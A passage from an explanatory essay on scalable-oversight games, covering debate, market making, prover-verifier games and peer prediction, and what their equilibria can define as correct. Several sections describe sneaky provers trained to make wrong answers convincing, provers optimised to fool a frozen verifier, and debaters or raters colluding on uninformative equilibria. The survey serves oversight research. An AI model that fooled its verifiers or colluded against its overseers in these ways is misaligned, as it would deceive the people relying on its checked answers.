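Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. If each player expects the other to expose every fake argument and to concede to every honest one, neither gains by lying. Alice gives the true answer and Bob concedes at once. A player who has already lied has no reason to keep lying, because earlier losses don't change the payoff from the next move.

### Can someone always expose a bad argument?

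This equilibrium depends on the essay's assumption that someone can explain the flaw in any bad argument. The assumption also applies to the explanations, so if one is bad, someone can explain what is wrong with it, and so on. Demski adapted the assumption from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis about outcomes that violate a person's values.

A commenter on the essay points out that the judge must understand the explanation and also see that it applies to the argument. Another asks what happens if each rebuttal takes twice as long as the argument it answers. If the first argument takes 10 minutes, the tenth takes 85 hours. A human judge could not hear the whole debate, even if every bad argument in it had an honest rebuttal.

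The assumption also doesn't cover true answers that have no good arguments. Suppose Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of this survives. If Alice answers "fish", Bob can object that she has given no reason, and she has no reply. Shah explains in the comments that he has been treating an honest answer as one supported by arguments that eventually have no rebuttals. By that definition, the honest answer is that we can't know what Plato ate. Demski accepts this as roughly what he means by honesty, but not as a definition of correctness.

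The game also covers fewer questions than the debates about primes, in which the judge accepted any count that Bob didn't dispute. Demski's judge assesses each claim on its merits and wouldn't accept a large count on trust. Demski therefore expects the game to work for NP-like problems, where the judge can check a proposed solution directly, but is unsure whether it will work for others.

### The dispute over zero-sum payoffs

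If every argument, honest or not, has some rebuttal that sounds convincing, the game has other equilibria. Suppose Alice rebuts everything Bob says, and Bob always concedes. If Bob tried an honest rebuttal, he would gain 1 point and then lose 2 with probability 0.8, so conceding is better. Alice gains by rebutting because Bob never answers. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and Alice can open with any answer. The same holds if the players swap roles.

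| Equilibrium | Alice's answer | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | True | 0 | 0 |
| Alice rebuts everything, Bob concedes | Anything | 0 | 0 |
| Bob rebuts everything, Alice concedes | Anything | −1.6 | +0.8 |

The players' payoffs differ between equilibria in this game, which could not happen in a zero-sum game. We can't recognise the honest equilibrium by its early concession, because Bob also concedes at once in the second row. An honest rebuttal is worth making only if the chance of losing points to a fake reply is below 1/2. Shah and Demski agree in the comments that this is a demanding condition.

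Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued for strictly opposed payoffs in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose Bob, the debater, starts with an even chance, and pointing out the flaw raises it to 55% if the judge isn't confused. He then wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge 10%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.09 if confusion counts as a draw, but −0.01 if it counts as a loss for both debaters. In the second case Bob does better by keeping quiet, which is worth 0.

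Kovařík worries more broadly that debaters whose interests aren't strictly opposed will weigh exposing flaws against keeping their combined reward high. Each convincing rebuttal in Demski's game lowers the combined score by 1, so two players could do better together by agreeing never to rebut anything. Even players with strictly opposed payoffs can sometimes cooperate when their beliefs differ. If Bob wants to harm Alice and thinks a chocolate is poisoned, while she thinks it is safe, both want her to eat it. Kovařík accepts this but expects few such disagreements between debaters that are copies of the same system.

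Demski wanted to drop zero-sum payoffs so that losing players would concede instead of continuing to argue in the hope of having the last word. Shah objected that continuing to argue isn't the same as winning. A larger penalty for not conceding doesn't solve the problem, because honesty wins anyway if fake replies run out in time, and no scoring rule can single out honesty if they never run out.

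Demski largely conceded, adding a note to the essay that it doesn't provide much of an argument for non-zero-sum scoring. He still thought that fake rebuttals, even if they always exist, might be harder to find than honest ones. That difference could help in training or in a definition that limits the players' computing power, but not in a definition that requires an answer to survive every possible opponent.

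### Market making

Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), replaces the two debaters with a predictor, Alice, and a persuader, Bob. For a yes-or-no question, Alice states the probability that the judge will answer "yes" at the end. Bob then makes an argument meant to change her prediction as much as possible, and she predicts again. They continue until her predictions stop changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

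If pₜ is Alice's prediction at step t, the payoffs for that step are:

Alice: p* log pₜ + (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)  
Bob: |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Alice's payoff is highest when pₜ = p*, so she tries to predict the judge's final opinion. Bob's payoff is the size of the change he causes, in either direction. Hubinger compares Alice's prediction to the price in a prediction market and Bob to a trader who can influence the event he is betting on. The idea resembles an earlier proposal by Katja Grace to pay a liar whenever their information changes your mind.

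Suppose the question is whether the judge should go to Bali:

| Bob's argument | Alice's prediction | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.70 | – |
| Your passport won't arrive in time | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| An expedited passport takes only two weeks | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| The expedited passport costs extra | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.60 | 0 |

Alice's prediction settles at 0.60 because nothing else Bob could say would change it. If she had foreseen all these arguments, she would have said 0.60 at the start, and none of them would have changed her mind. A market-making definition would therefore define the correct answer as the prediction that no further argument would change, even if nobody makes the arguments.

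Bob earns a full point in this example even though the prediction ends only 0.10 from where it began. If he planned ahead, he could earn points for moving the prediction both ways by mentioning the passport problem first and the solution later. Hubinger therefore requires both players to be *myopic*, meaning they care only about their payoff for the current step. A myopic Bob immediately reveals everything that pushes the prediction in his chosen direction.

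### Whether the order of the arguments matters

If the judge gives every argument the same weight whatever came before it, the final opinion depends only on which arguments the judge has heard. The detective-story experiment suggests that real judges may not do this.

A commenter on Hubinger's post imagines a more extreme case, in which an argument persuades the judge to run out of the room. No later argument can change the judge's mind, so the prediction stops changing. A different opening argument could have led to a different final prediction.

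*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) requires that the order in which a trader submits evidence and bets shouldn't matter. In one version of the market, the evidence decides the outcome. Once traders have submitted a fixed number of pieces, the market draws an answer at random, favouring answers that more of the pieces support. The order of the pieces doesn't affect how many support each answer, but the outcome still depends on which pieces arrive before the market closes.

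A limit on the number of arguments can also leave Hubinger's game without a stable prediction. Suppose a coin has landed heads, and Bob has time for one argument. The judge's final probability of heads will be 1 if Bob shows the coin and 0.5 if he doesn't. If Alice predicts 1, Bob gains by hiding the coin, and if she predicts 0.5, he gains by showing it. In equilibrium, Bob chooses at random, as in Matching Pennies, showing the coin half the time, and Alice predicts 0.75, although both know that it landed heads. The problem disappears if the game can't end until the judge has seen the coin.

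### Whether a settled opinion is correct

Alice's payoff depends on the judge's opinion, not on the truth. If she knows that the answer is "no" but that the judge will end up believing "yes", she should predict "yes". Hossain and colleagues similarly distinguish between a trader's belief about an event and their belief about the market's verdict. In their main example, traders bet on which of two language models is better at some task and submit test questions as evidence. A trader who believes the first model is better should still bet on the second if the submitted questions are likely to favour it.

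A market price can also settle before the traders have combined what they know. Suppose an asset pays 1 if two fair coins landed differently and 0 if they landed the same. One trader has seen only the first coin, and another has seen only the second. Each thinks the asset has a 1/2 chance of paying 1, so the price can stay at 0.5, even though their two observations together determine the payoff.

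Ostrovsky (2012) proved that, for a broad class of assets called "separable", the price approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information in every equilibrium. The asset in the example isn't separable. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends the result to myopic traders, showing that they always combine their information if and only if the asset is separable.

Hubinger's game can get stuck in the same way if Bob can show only one coin per argument and Alice's prediction follows what the judge currently believes. Showing the first coin leaves the prediction at 0.5, so a myopic Bob has no incentive to show it, even though showing a second coin would then settle the question. A definition should therefore require that no *series* of further arguments would move the prediction.

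The example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each lands heads 60% of the time, a trader who sees heads puts the chance that the coins differ at 0.4, and one who sees tails puts it at 0.6, so the first trade reveals what that trader saw. *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* (2020) proves that the price reaches the true value for a class of similar questions when all the facts have the same bias.

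Long calculations are another problem. If each argument can add only two numbers, the judge needs about N arguments to check a sum of N numbers, while debaters can follow one disputed part of the sum in about log N steps. Hubinger suggests letting Bob cite Alice's predictions about smaller questions. But wrong predictions can then support each other, as HCH's answers can when people pass questions around in a circle. Bob could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, then defend that prediction by citing "8 − 5 = 2". A judge who could check only the step between the two equations would find nothing wrong. Another argument might break the circle, but the rules don't guarantee that one exists.

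In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version with 16 language models on five sets of questions. One copy of a model made predictions and another tried to change them. They stopped once the prediction had settled, meaning the last three were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten predictions. Final predictions were more accurate than first ones in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in the other 22. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of about 20 percentage points to a loss of 3.5.

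These results concern opinions that stopped changing under the arguments the models found, which may be far from the best available. There was also no separate judge, so the predictor was effectively forecasting its own opinion. The threshold of 0.2 is loose enough that predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would count as settled, even though the favoured answer changed from "no" to "yes".

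## Prover-verifier games: which order of play gives the right equilibrium

In the earlier games, someone sets the judge's decision rule before the players start. In a prover-verifier game, the judge is also a player, called the verifier, which chooses its own standard of proof and gets a better payoff when its verdicts are right. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 to see whether AI systems could learn methods of proof that nobody had designed for them. If the games work as definitions of correct answers, we might not need to describe the judge, because the equilibrium would determine it.

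### A verifier paid for accuracy and a prover paid for "yes"

Suppose the verifier sees a large number x, which is equally likely to be a prime or the product of two large primes, and has to say whether it is composite. The verifier can do only one division, which is practically useless without a hint. The prover knows the factors and sends a message z. The verifier then states a probability that x is composite. Let y be the true label, 1 for composite and 0 for prime. The players try to minimise these losses:

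Verifier's loss: the average of −log p(y | x, z)  
Prover's loss: the average of −log p(1 | x, z)

Here p(y | x, z) is the probability that the verifier gives to label y after seeing the number and the message. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for a probability of 1/2, and infinite for a probability of 0. So the verifier's loss is lower when it gives the correct label a higher probability, while the prover's loss is lower when the verifier gives "composite" a higher probability, whether or not the number is composite.

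The players have the same goal when x is composite and opposite goals when it is prime, so the game is not zero-sum, and each player's payoff can differ between equilibria. In the desired equilibrium, the prover names a factor other than 1 and x whenever there is one. The verifier checks the message by division and answers 1 if it is such a factor and 0 otherwise.

### Eight orders of play

The prover always sends its message before the verifier gives a verdict, but the order in which they fix their strategies can vary. A strategy is a player's complete rule for what to send or how to answer. The players may fix their strategies together or one after the other, and the number may arrive before, between or after their choices. Anil and colleagues compare all eight orders. In the table, a "good protocol" is complete and sound.

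| Order | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, number | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, number, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players together, number | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, number | No | No | The prover sends only noise |
| Prover, number, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
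| Number, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Number, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Number, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its rule after the number arrives. For any single number, either "always say composite" or "always say prime" has a loss of 0. The verifier may be unable to tell which, but an equilibrium requires only that its rule is the best one available, not that the verifier could have found it. So "always say composite" is an equilibrium rule for 91, even though it involves no division or proof.

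If the prover commits first, it does best to reveal nothing. If it commits to naming a factor whenever it can, the verifier recognises every prime and gives "composite" a probability of 0 for those numbers, so the prover's average loss is infinite. If it instead commits to always sending "1", the verifier can only give each answer a probability of 1/2, and the prover's loss is 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of drowning out information with noise.

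The shape of the loss function explains the prover's preference. Whatever the prover commits to, the verifier's best response gives "composite" an average probability of 1/2, because half the numbers are composite. The prover can only affect how much the probability varies around that average. Since −log rises more steeply as the probability falls, any variation increases the prover's average loss.

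### Why the verifier has to commit first

When both players choose simultaneously, the good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Suppose the prover always sends "1" and the verifier always answers 1/2. The prover can't gain by changing its messages, because the verifier gives the same answer to all of them. The verifier can't gain either, because it can't recognise primes unaided and the message doesn't help. If it alone started checking for factors, it would call every number prime. The players can leave this *uninformative equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information about the truth, only if both change at once.

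This equilibrium disappears if the verifier commits before the number arrives and the prover responds. Let v* be the rule of accepting exactly those messages that are proper factors:

1. If the verifier commits to v*, the prover's best response is to name a factor of every composite, and no message works for a prime. The verifier's loss is 0.
2. The verifier can therefore always get a loss of 0, so its loss must be 0 in every equilibrium.
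3. If a rule gave some prime any chance of passing, the prover would send the message that does it. If a rule left some composite without a fully convincing message, the verifier would sometimes be wrong there. Either way its loss would be above 0, so an equilibrium rule has neither fault.

The logarithm causes a technical problem in the first step. Under v*, every prime gives the prover an infinite loss, so its average loss is infinite even if it never names a factor. The argument works if we compare the prover's options separately for each number, or if we cap the loss.

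Anil and colleagues tried the game on two toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to judge the colour of a small plus sign in an image, but could examine only the parts it chose to look at. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. To test the trained verifier, they froze it and went on optimising the messages against it. On a measure of resistance to false claims that runs from 0 to 1, the verifier scored at least 0.99, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.

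### The assumption that a good protocol exists

The proof starts from v*, so it needs a complete and sound rule to be among those the verifier can use. Anil and colleagues state this as an assumption. With f(x) for the true label and p for the prover's strategy, some available rule v* must satisfy

∃p ∀x: v*(x, p(x)) = f(x)  
∀p ∀x: if v*(x, p(x)) = 1, then f(x) = 1

The first line is completeness and the second is soundness. In the example, both hold for the claim "x is composite". They fail for "x is prime", because no single division can confirm that a large number has no factors. A verifier that commits first would then choose the best compromise between accepting composites and rejecting primes, and the theorem would not guarantee anything about its verdicts.

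The assumption is also doubtful when the answer depends on human judgment, because a single prover generally can't give short proofs about a black-box judge. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), researchers have so far avoided this limit by assuming either an honest opponent, as in debate, or a computation that tolerates errors. That paper instead relies on a trusted party who signs the judge's answers.

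*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any of the AI systems. Its method lets the verifier return a model to an earlier state and question it again without the model remembering the previous run. The objection is weaker against debate used as a definition, because that definition already requires an answer to beat every possible opponent.

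When the verifier is a language model, whether the assumption holds depends partly on that model's knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that completeness and soundness don't automatically hold for a language model that has stopped learning. The paper's strong results came from physics and chemistry questions on which the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover.

### Allowing errors, more messages and more provers

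Anil and colleagues' theorem requires a protocol with no errors. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that this is a severe restriction. A verifier that must never accept a false claim can check only problems in NP, however long the conversation, and a single message could already prove those. Allowing the verifier to accept a false claim with some limited probability extends conversations with one prover to all of PSPACE, the same class as debate.

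A protocol is valid if its two worst-case error probabilities, for rejecting a true claim and for accepting a false one, add up to less than 1. The verifier then accepts every true claim more often than any false one, so repeating the protocol enough times distinguishes true claims from false ones. Valid protocols and equilibria no longer coincide if the verifier minimises its average loss rather than its worst-case loss, because it can then neglect rare cases.

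Suppose 90% of the numbers are composites of a common kind, 5% are composites of a rare kind, and 5% are primes. The verifier has one test that accepts only the common kind and another that accepts only the rare kind. If it picks between these tests at random, it accepts every composite half the time and never accepts a prime, which is a valid protocol, but its average loss is 0.95. It can cut this loss to 0.1 by choosing at random between running the test for common composites and saying "composite" without testing. It then accepts rare composites and primes equally often, so repeating the protocol can't separate them.

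Hammond and Adam-Day therefore base the payoffs on the worst case. If c is the highest probability of rejecting a true claim and s is the highest probability of accepting a false one, the verifier's loss is c + s and the prover's is c − s. They prove that, whenever a valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first. In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of its best result by up to a fixed tolerance. This tolerance is large, almost 0.8 if the lowest achievable c + s is 0.2, so the theorem is close to a restatement of the requirement that c + s be less than 1.

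Adding a second prover extends the game to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Unlike debaters, both provers want the verifier to accept. They can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during the game, so the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. The equilibrium concept has to allow for this planning, so Hammond and Adam-Day use a *correlated* equilibrium, in which the provers may base their choices on a shared random signal.

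In the main experiment, GPT-4o provers tried to convince GPT-4o-mini verifiers that Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. The verifiers' accuracy was around 11% higher when they trained with one or two provers than when they trained alone. However, when the experimenters replaced some of the verifiers' guesses during training with the true labels, the verifiers that trained alone also became much more accurate, so part of their earlier disadvantage came from the training method.

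### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to school mathematics problems. The verifier scores a written solution between 0 and 1 instead of judging a yes-or-no question. The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, chosen at random. In the helpful role it should give a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role an incorrect one that the verifier accepts.

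The verifier's loss is 0 only if it scores correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the role (q = 1) or not (q = 0):

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂  
r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Fitting the role thus always matters more than being convincing. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the verifier commits first, a protocol is complete and sound exactly when it is part of an equilibrium. This is because a verifier choosing in advance would avoid any rule that gives an incorrect solution a score above 0, since the sneaky prover would find that solution. The theorem assumes that the provers can use any strategy and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

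In the experiment, all the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The experimenters alternated between training the verifier on the provers' solutions and training the provers against the new verifier. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and got 75. As the rounds went on, sneaky provers generally needed more training to find mistakes that the verifier accepted.

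Kirchner and colleagues also gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgments. A prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Training in the game kept solutions as easy for people to judge as they were at the start, but improved accuracy only half as much. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

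A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to weak provers and garbled solutions, perhaps because it couldn't check solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to detect, but this finding is less certain because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider flawed.

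### Separating solving from explaining

The theorem implies no loss of accuracy, since the helpful prover in equilibrium always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts. The loss arises because one model has to learn both to solve problems and to explain its solutions in a checkable way. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide these tasks between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing, and receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

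This changes the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to get every problem right, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the solver's answer is right. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the protocol is complete and sound in this sense and the translator keeps the solver's answer. In equilibrium, if the solver is wrong, the translator repeats the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

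| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost vanished. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they used small models from 2023 and 2024. They also note that the single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

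Some evidence suggests that accuracy and clarity conflict in models that never played such a game. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of the written reasoning of 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. But the relationship is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

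### What the true labels do

All these games use the true label in the verifier's payoff. Kirchner and colleagues also use it to reward the provers, and Kim and Lee show it to the sneaky translator. This is fine for training on problems with known answers, but it makes the equilibrium circular as a definition of correctness. If we define a composite number as one that the equilibrium verifier accepts, we need the verifier's payoffs to work out the equilibrium, and we need to know which numbers are composite to work out the payoffs.

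The circular definition also doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. If whoever sets the payoffs labels 91 as prime, the equilibrium verifier accepts factors for every composite number except 91. The game is complete and sound relative to its labels, as it would be relative to many other sets of labels. As in Hintikka's game, someone would have to decide the borderline cases of "honest" before play could begin.

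Once the labels are fixed, the game defines what counts as a checkable justification. A true claim is checkable by a given class of verifiers if some verifier in the class has a complete and sound protocol for claims of that kind. A message justifies the claim if the verifier accepts it under such a protocol. This explains why a factor justifies the claim that a number is composite, while the prover's assurance doesn't, even when it is true.

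Which messages the verifier should accept still depends partly on convention. For example, the players could agree that the prover sends the factor plus 1 and the verifier subtracts 1 before dividing. It depends even more on what the verifier can do. In Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, a solution is correct if its final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could therefore accept the bare answer "45" and reject every other number, and the protocol would be complete and sound without any explanation. The game requires an explanation only because the verifier can't solve every problem itself. Hammond and Adam-Day define the game so that the prover can solve the problem alone and the verifier can't.

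They also contrast their approach with self-proving models, which learn to prove their answers to a fixed, hand-designed verifier. If the designers can prove that the verifier is sound, its verdicts don't depend on labels. But that proof requires a precise definition of a correct answer, so this approach avoids the circularity only where we already have the definition the game was supposed to supply.

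### If only the training questions have labels

One reply is that the game needs true labels only for the training questions. After that, we could freeze the verifier and call a new answer correct if some prover can convince it. This has the general form of a game definition, and nobody has to describe the judge by hand. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the ability to write and check clear solutions might carry over from fields with labels to fields where labels are hard to get.

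However, the labels don't determine how the verifier will treat new questions. Suppose the training questions are all the numbers from 2 to 999. Every composite number in this range has a factor of 31 or less, so two different rules fit the labels perfectly:

- Accept any factor other than 1 and the number itself.
- Accept such a factor only if it is 31 or less.

Both rules are complete and sound on every training question, and both give the verifier a loss of 0. But a prover can convince only the first verifier that 1,517, which is 37 × 41, is composite. If the frozen verifier defines "composite", then 1,517 is composite only under the first rule, and the game provides no basis for choosing between the two rules.

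Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which good performance on labelled examples carries over to all questions. One is that the worst error on the examples is close to the worst error overall. The second rule violates this condition because it makes no errors up to 999 but is certain to make one at 1,517. But if a word has no independent definition, the errors that the condition refers to are not yet defined.

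We could instead accept a verdict only if every verifier that fits the labels agrees on it. Without restrictions on the verifiers, they would agree on almost nothing beyond the labeled numbers. If we allow only rules that treat large and small factors alike, they agree that 1,517 is composite, but then this restriction, not the labels or the equilibrium, determines how "composite" applies to new numbers. An actual language model's architecture and earlier training would restrict the rules in ways that nobody has written down.

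A frozen verifier also has to withstand the best possible prover, which is a harder test than it faced in training. Kirchner and colleagues trained some provers only to get high scores from a fixed verifier, regardless of correctness, and stopped training when fewer than 20% of their answers were right. Repeated rounds of retraining generally made the verifiers harder to fool, but each round used true labels for the new solutions. Where there are no labels, Kirchner and colleagues suggest rewarding the verifier for signals such as consistency between answers. This reward removes the circularity, but a verifier could then do well by being consistently wrong.

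## Peer prediction: games with no judge

Peer prediction needs no judge and no true labels, which a prover-verifier game uses to set the verifier's payoff. Several people answer the same question separately, and an operator pays each person based on how their answer compares with the others'. Economists designed these games for questions with no outcome to check, such as whether a product is good. If everyone does best by answering truthfully, we could define the correct answer as the one the players give.

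Paying people to agree with each other doesn't ensure that they report honestly. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which half of all products are high quality, and 85% of users like a high-quality product while 45% like a low-quality one. If Alice dislikes a product, there is still a 54% chance that Bob likes it. If she were paid for matching Bob's report and expected him to be honest, she would do better to say that she liked it.

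### Paying for a good prediction

Miller and his co-authors instead have the operator turn Alice's answer into a prediction of Bob's. If she says "yes, I liked it", the percentages above imply that Bob will say "yes" with probability 0.712. If she says "no", that probability is 0.536. Alice's payment is the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of Bob's actual answer. The payments are negative, but the operator can add a constant to all of them without changing anyone's incentives.

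Suppose Bob tells the truth and Alice disliked the product. Her expected payments are:

Saying "no": 0.536 × ln 0.536 + 0.464 × ln 0.464 = −0.69  
Saying "yes": 0.536 × ln 0.712 + 0.464 × ln 0.288 = −0.76

If Alice liked it, her expected score is −0.60 for "yes" and −0.67 for "no". Telling the truth scores better whether or not she liked it, because the operator then uses the probabilities Alice believes, and a logarithmic score is highest on average for those probabilities.

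Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, but so is always saying "yes". If Bob says "yes" whatever he thinks, Alice gets ln 0.712 for "yes" and only ln 0.536 for "no".

| What both players do | Alice's average payment | Her payment if she alone says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | −0.63 | −0.70 |
| Always say "yes" | −0.34 | −0.62 |
| Always say "no" | −0.77 | −1.24 |

If both players always say "yes", they earn more than by telling the truth, and the operator learns nothing about the product. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), games of this kind always have an uninformative equilibrium, as when a verifier ignores the prover. With two players, two possible answers and a single question, at least one such equilibrium pays more than truth-telling.

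With three or more players, the operator can subtract another player's earnings from each player's payment, so the payments add up to zero. The group can't then gain by agreeing to say "yes". But truth-telling also pays zero on average, so the payments give the players no reason to prefer it to the other equilibria.

The operator also has to know the percentages. Miller and his co-authors suggest estimating them from past ratings. For a word like "honest", the operator has to know, before the game has defined the word, how people who call a summary honest expect others to judge it.

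### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, collects this information from the players. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part rewards answers that are "surprisingly common":

score for an answer = ln (actual share giving it ÷ average predicted share)

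*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes", but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. Suppose also that everyone knows these figures and initially thinks both cases equally likely. Someone inclined to say "yes" then predicts that 78% will say "yes", while someone inclined to say "no" predicts 66%.

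| Is Philadelphia the capital? | Actual "yes" and "no" | Average prediction | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60%, 40% | 73%, 26% | −0.20 | +0.42 |
| Yes | 90%, 10% | 77%, 23% | +0.16 | −0.83 |

(The averages are geometric means, so they need not add up to 100%.)

If everyone else is honest, a person inclined to say "yes" expects a score of 0.02 for saying "yes" and −0.33 for saying "no". A person inclined to say "no" expects 0.17 for "no" and −0.12 for "yes". Both do best by being honest, and the true answer gets the higher score even though most people reject it.

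Prelec and colleagues turn this into a rule: pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted. On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. They also show why votes and stated confidence aren't enough to identify the correct answer. In one pair of examples, two thirds of people say "yes" to each question, with the same levels of confidence, but the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. People's predictions of how others will answer distinguish the two questions.

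The rule also gives a reasonable result when readers widely recognise a case as borderline. If half the readers call a summary honest and everyone predicted that half would, both answers score 0 and neither wins. But if readers had predicted that 60% would call it honest, "not honest" would win, even though nobody had learned anything new about the summary.

### Comparing answers to many questions

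The truth serum's guarantee requires a very large group. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) gives a method that needs only a few people per question, provided each person answers several similar questions. In the simplest version, Alice gets 1 point if she and Bob agree on a shared question. She loses 1 point if her answer to a second question matches his answer to a third. The subtraction removes the agreement we would expect from their habits alone.

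In the product example, two truthful users agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and about different products 54.5% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.08, on average. If both always say "yes", they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn 0. They also earn 0 on average if they answer by tossing coins. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that for questions with two answers, no equilibrium has a higher expected payoff than truth-telling with full effort.

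However, one other informative equilibrium pays just as much. If Alice and Bob both swap "yes" and "no", they agree as often as before and still earn 0.08. If only one of them swaps, both earn −0.08, so neither wants to switch back alone. Yuqing Kong's scoring method in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) makes truth-telling a best strategy whatever the others do. If Alice expects a well-informed peer to be truthful, the method also guarantees that truth-telling pays strictly more than any strategy that doesn't merely relabel the answers, but relabelling may pay the same.

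Dasgupta and Ghosh also consider adding people the operator trusts to be truthful. Even a small chance of comparison with such a person gives Alice a reason to abandon "always yes", since telling the truth then earns more than 0. But a small chance does not stop the swap, because if 99% of the others swap and 1% are truthful, swapping still earns 98% of 0.08. Ruling out every wrong equilibrium, which economists call full implementation, would require something that ties the words to their usual meanings.

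### Labels that are too similar

With more than two possible answers, players can gain by ignoring fine distinctions. Suppose readers consider 30% of summaries honest, 30% mostly honest and 40% dishonest. Two readers choose the same label for 58% of the summaries, and for another 24% one says "honest" and the other "mostly honest". They would agree 34% of the time by chance, so telling the truth earns them 0.58 − 0.34 = 0.24. If both label the first two categories "honest", they agree 82% of the time against 52% by chance, and earn 0.30.

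Shnayder and colleagues looked for this problem in 325,523 assessments that students in online courses made of each other's work. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades were free of it, and every question with more than three had it.

They instead reward any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict, not only exact matches. No strategy then earns more than telling the truth. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the operator must know which pairs these are, and that truth-telling is sure to be strictly best only if no two answers have the same pattern of pairs. In the example, "honest" and "mostly honest" have the same pattern, so readers earn the same whichever of the two they choose and have no incentive to draw the line between them in any particular place.

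Players can also coordinate on something other than the question. Suppose half the summaries are longer than a page, and both readers call those honest and the rest dishonest. Their answers always match on the same summary and match half the time on different summaries, so they earn 0.5, more than careful readers with real disagreements would earn. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposed remedy of checking some answers against the truth, but that would be circular if the game is meant to define truth.

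### The consensus game

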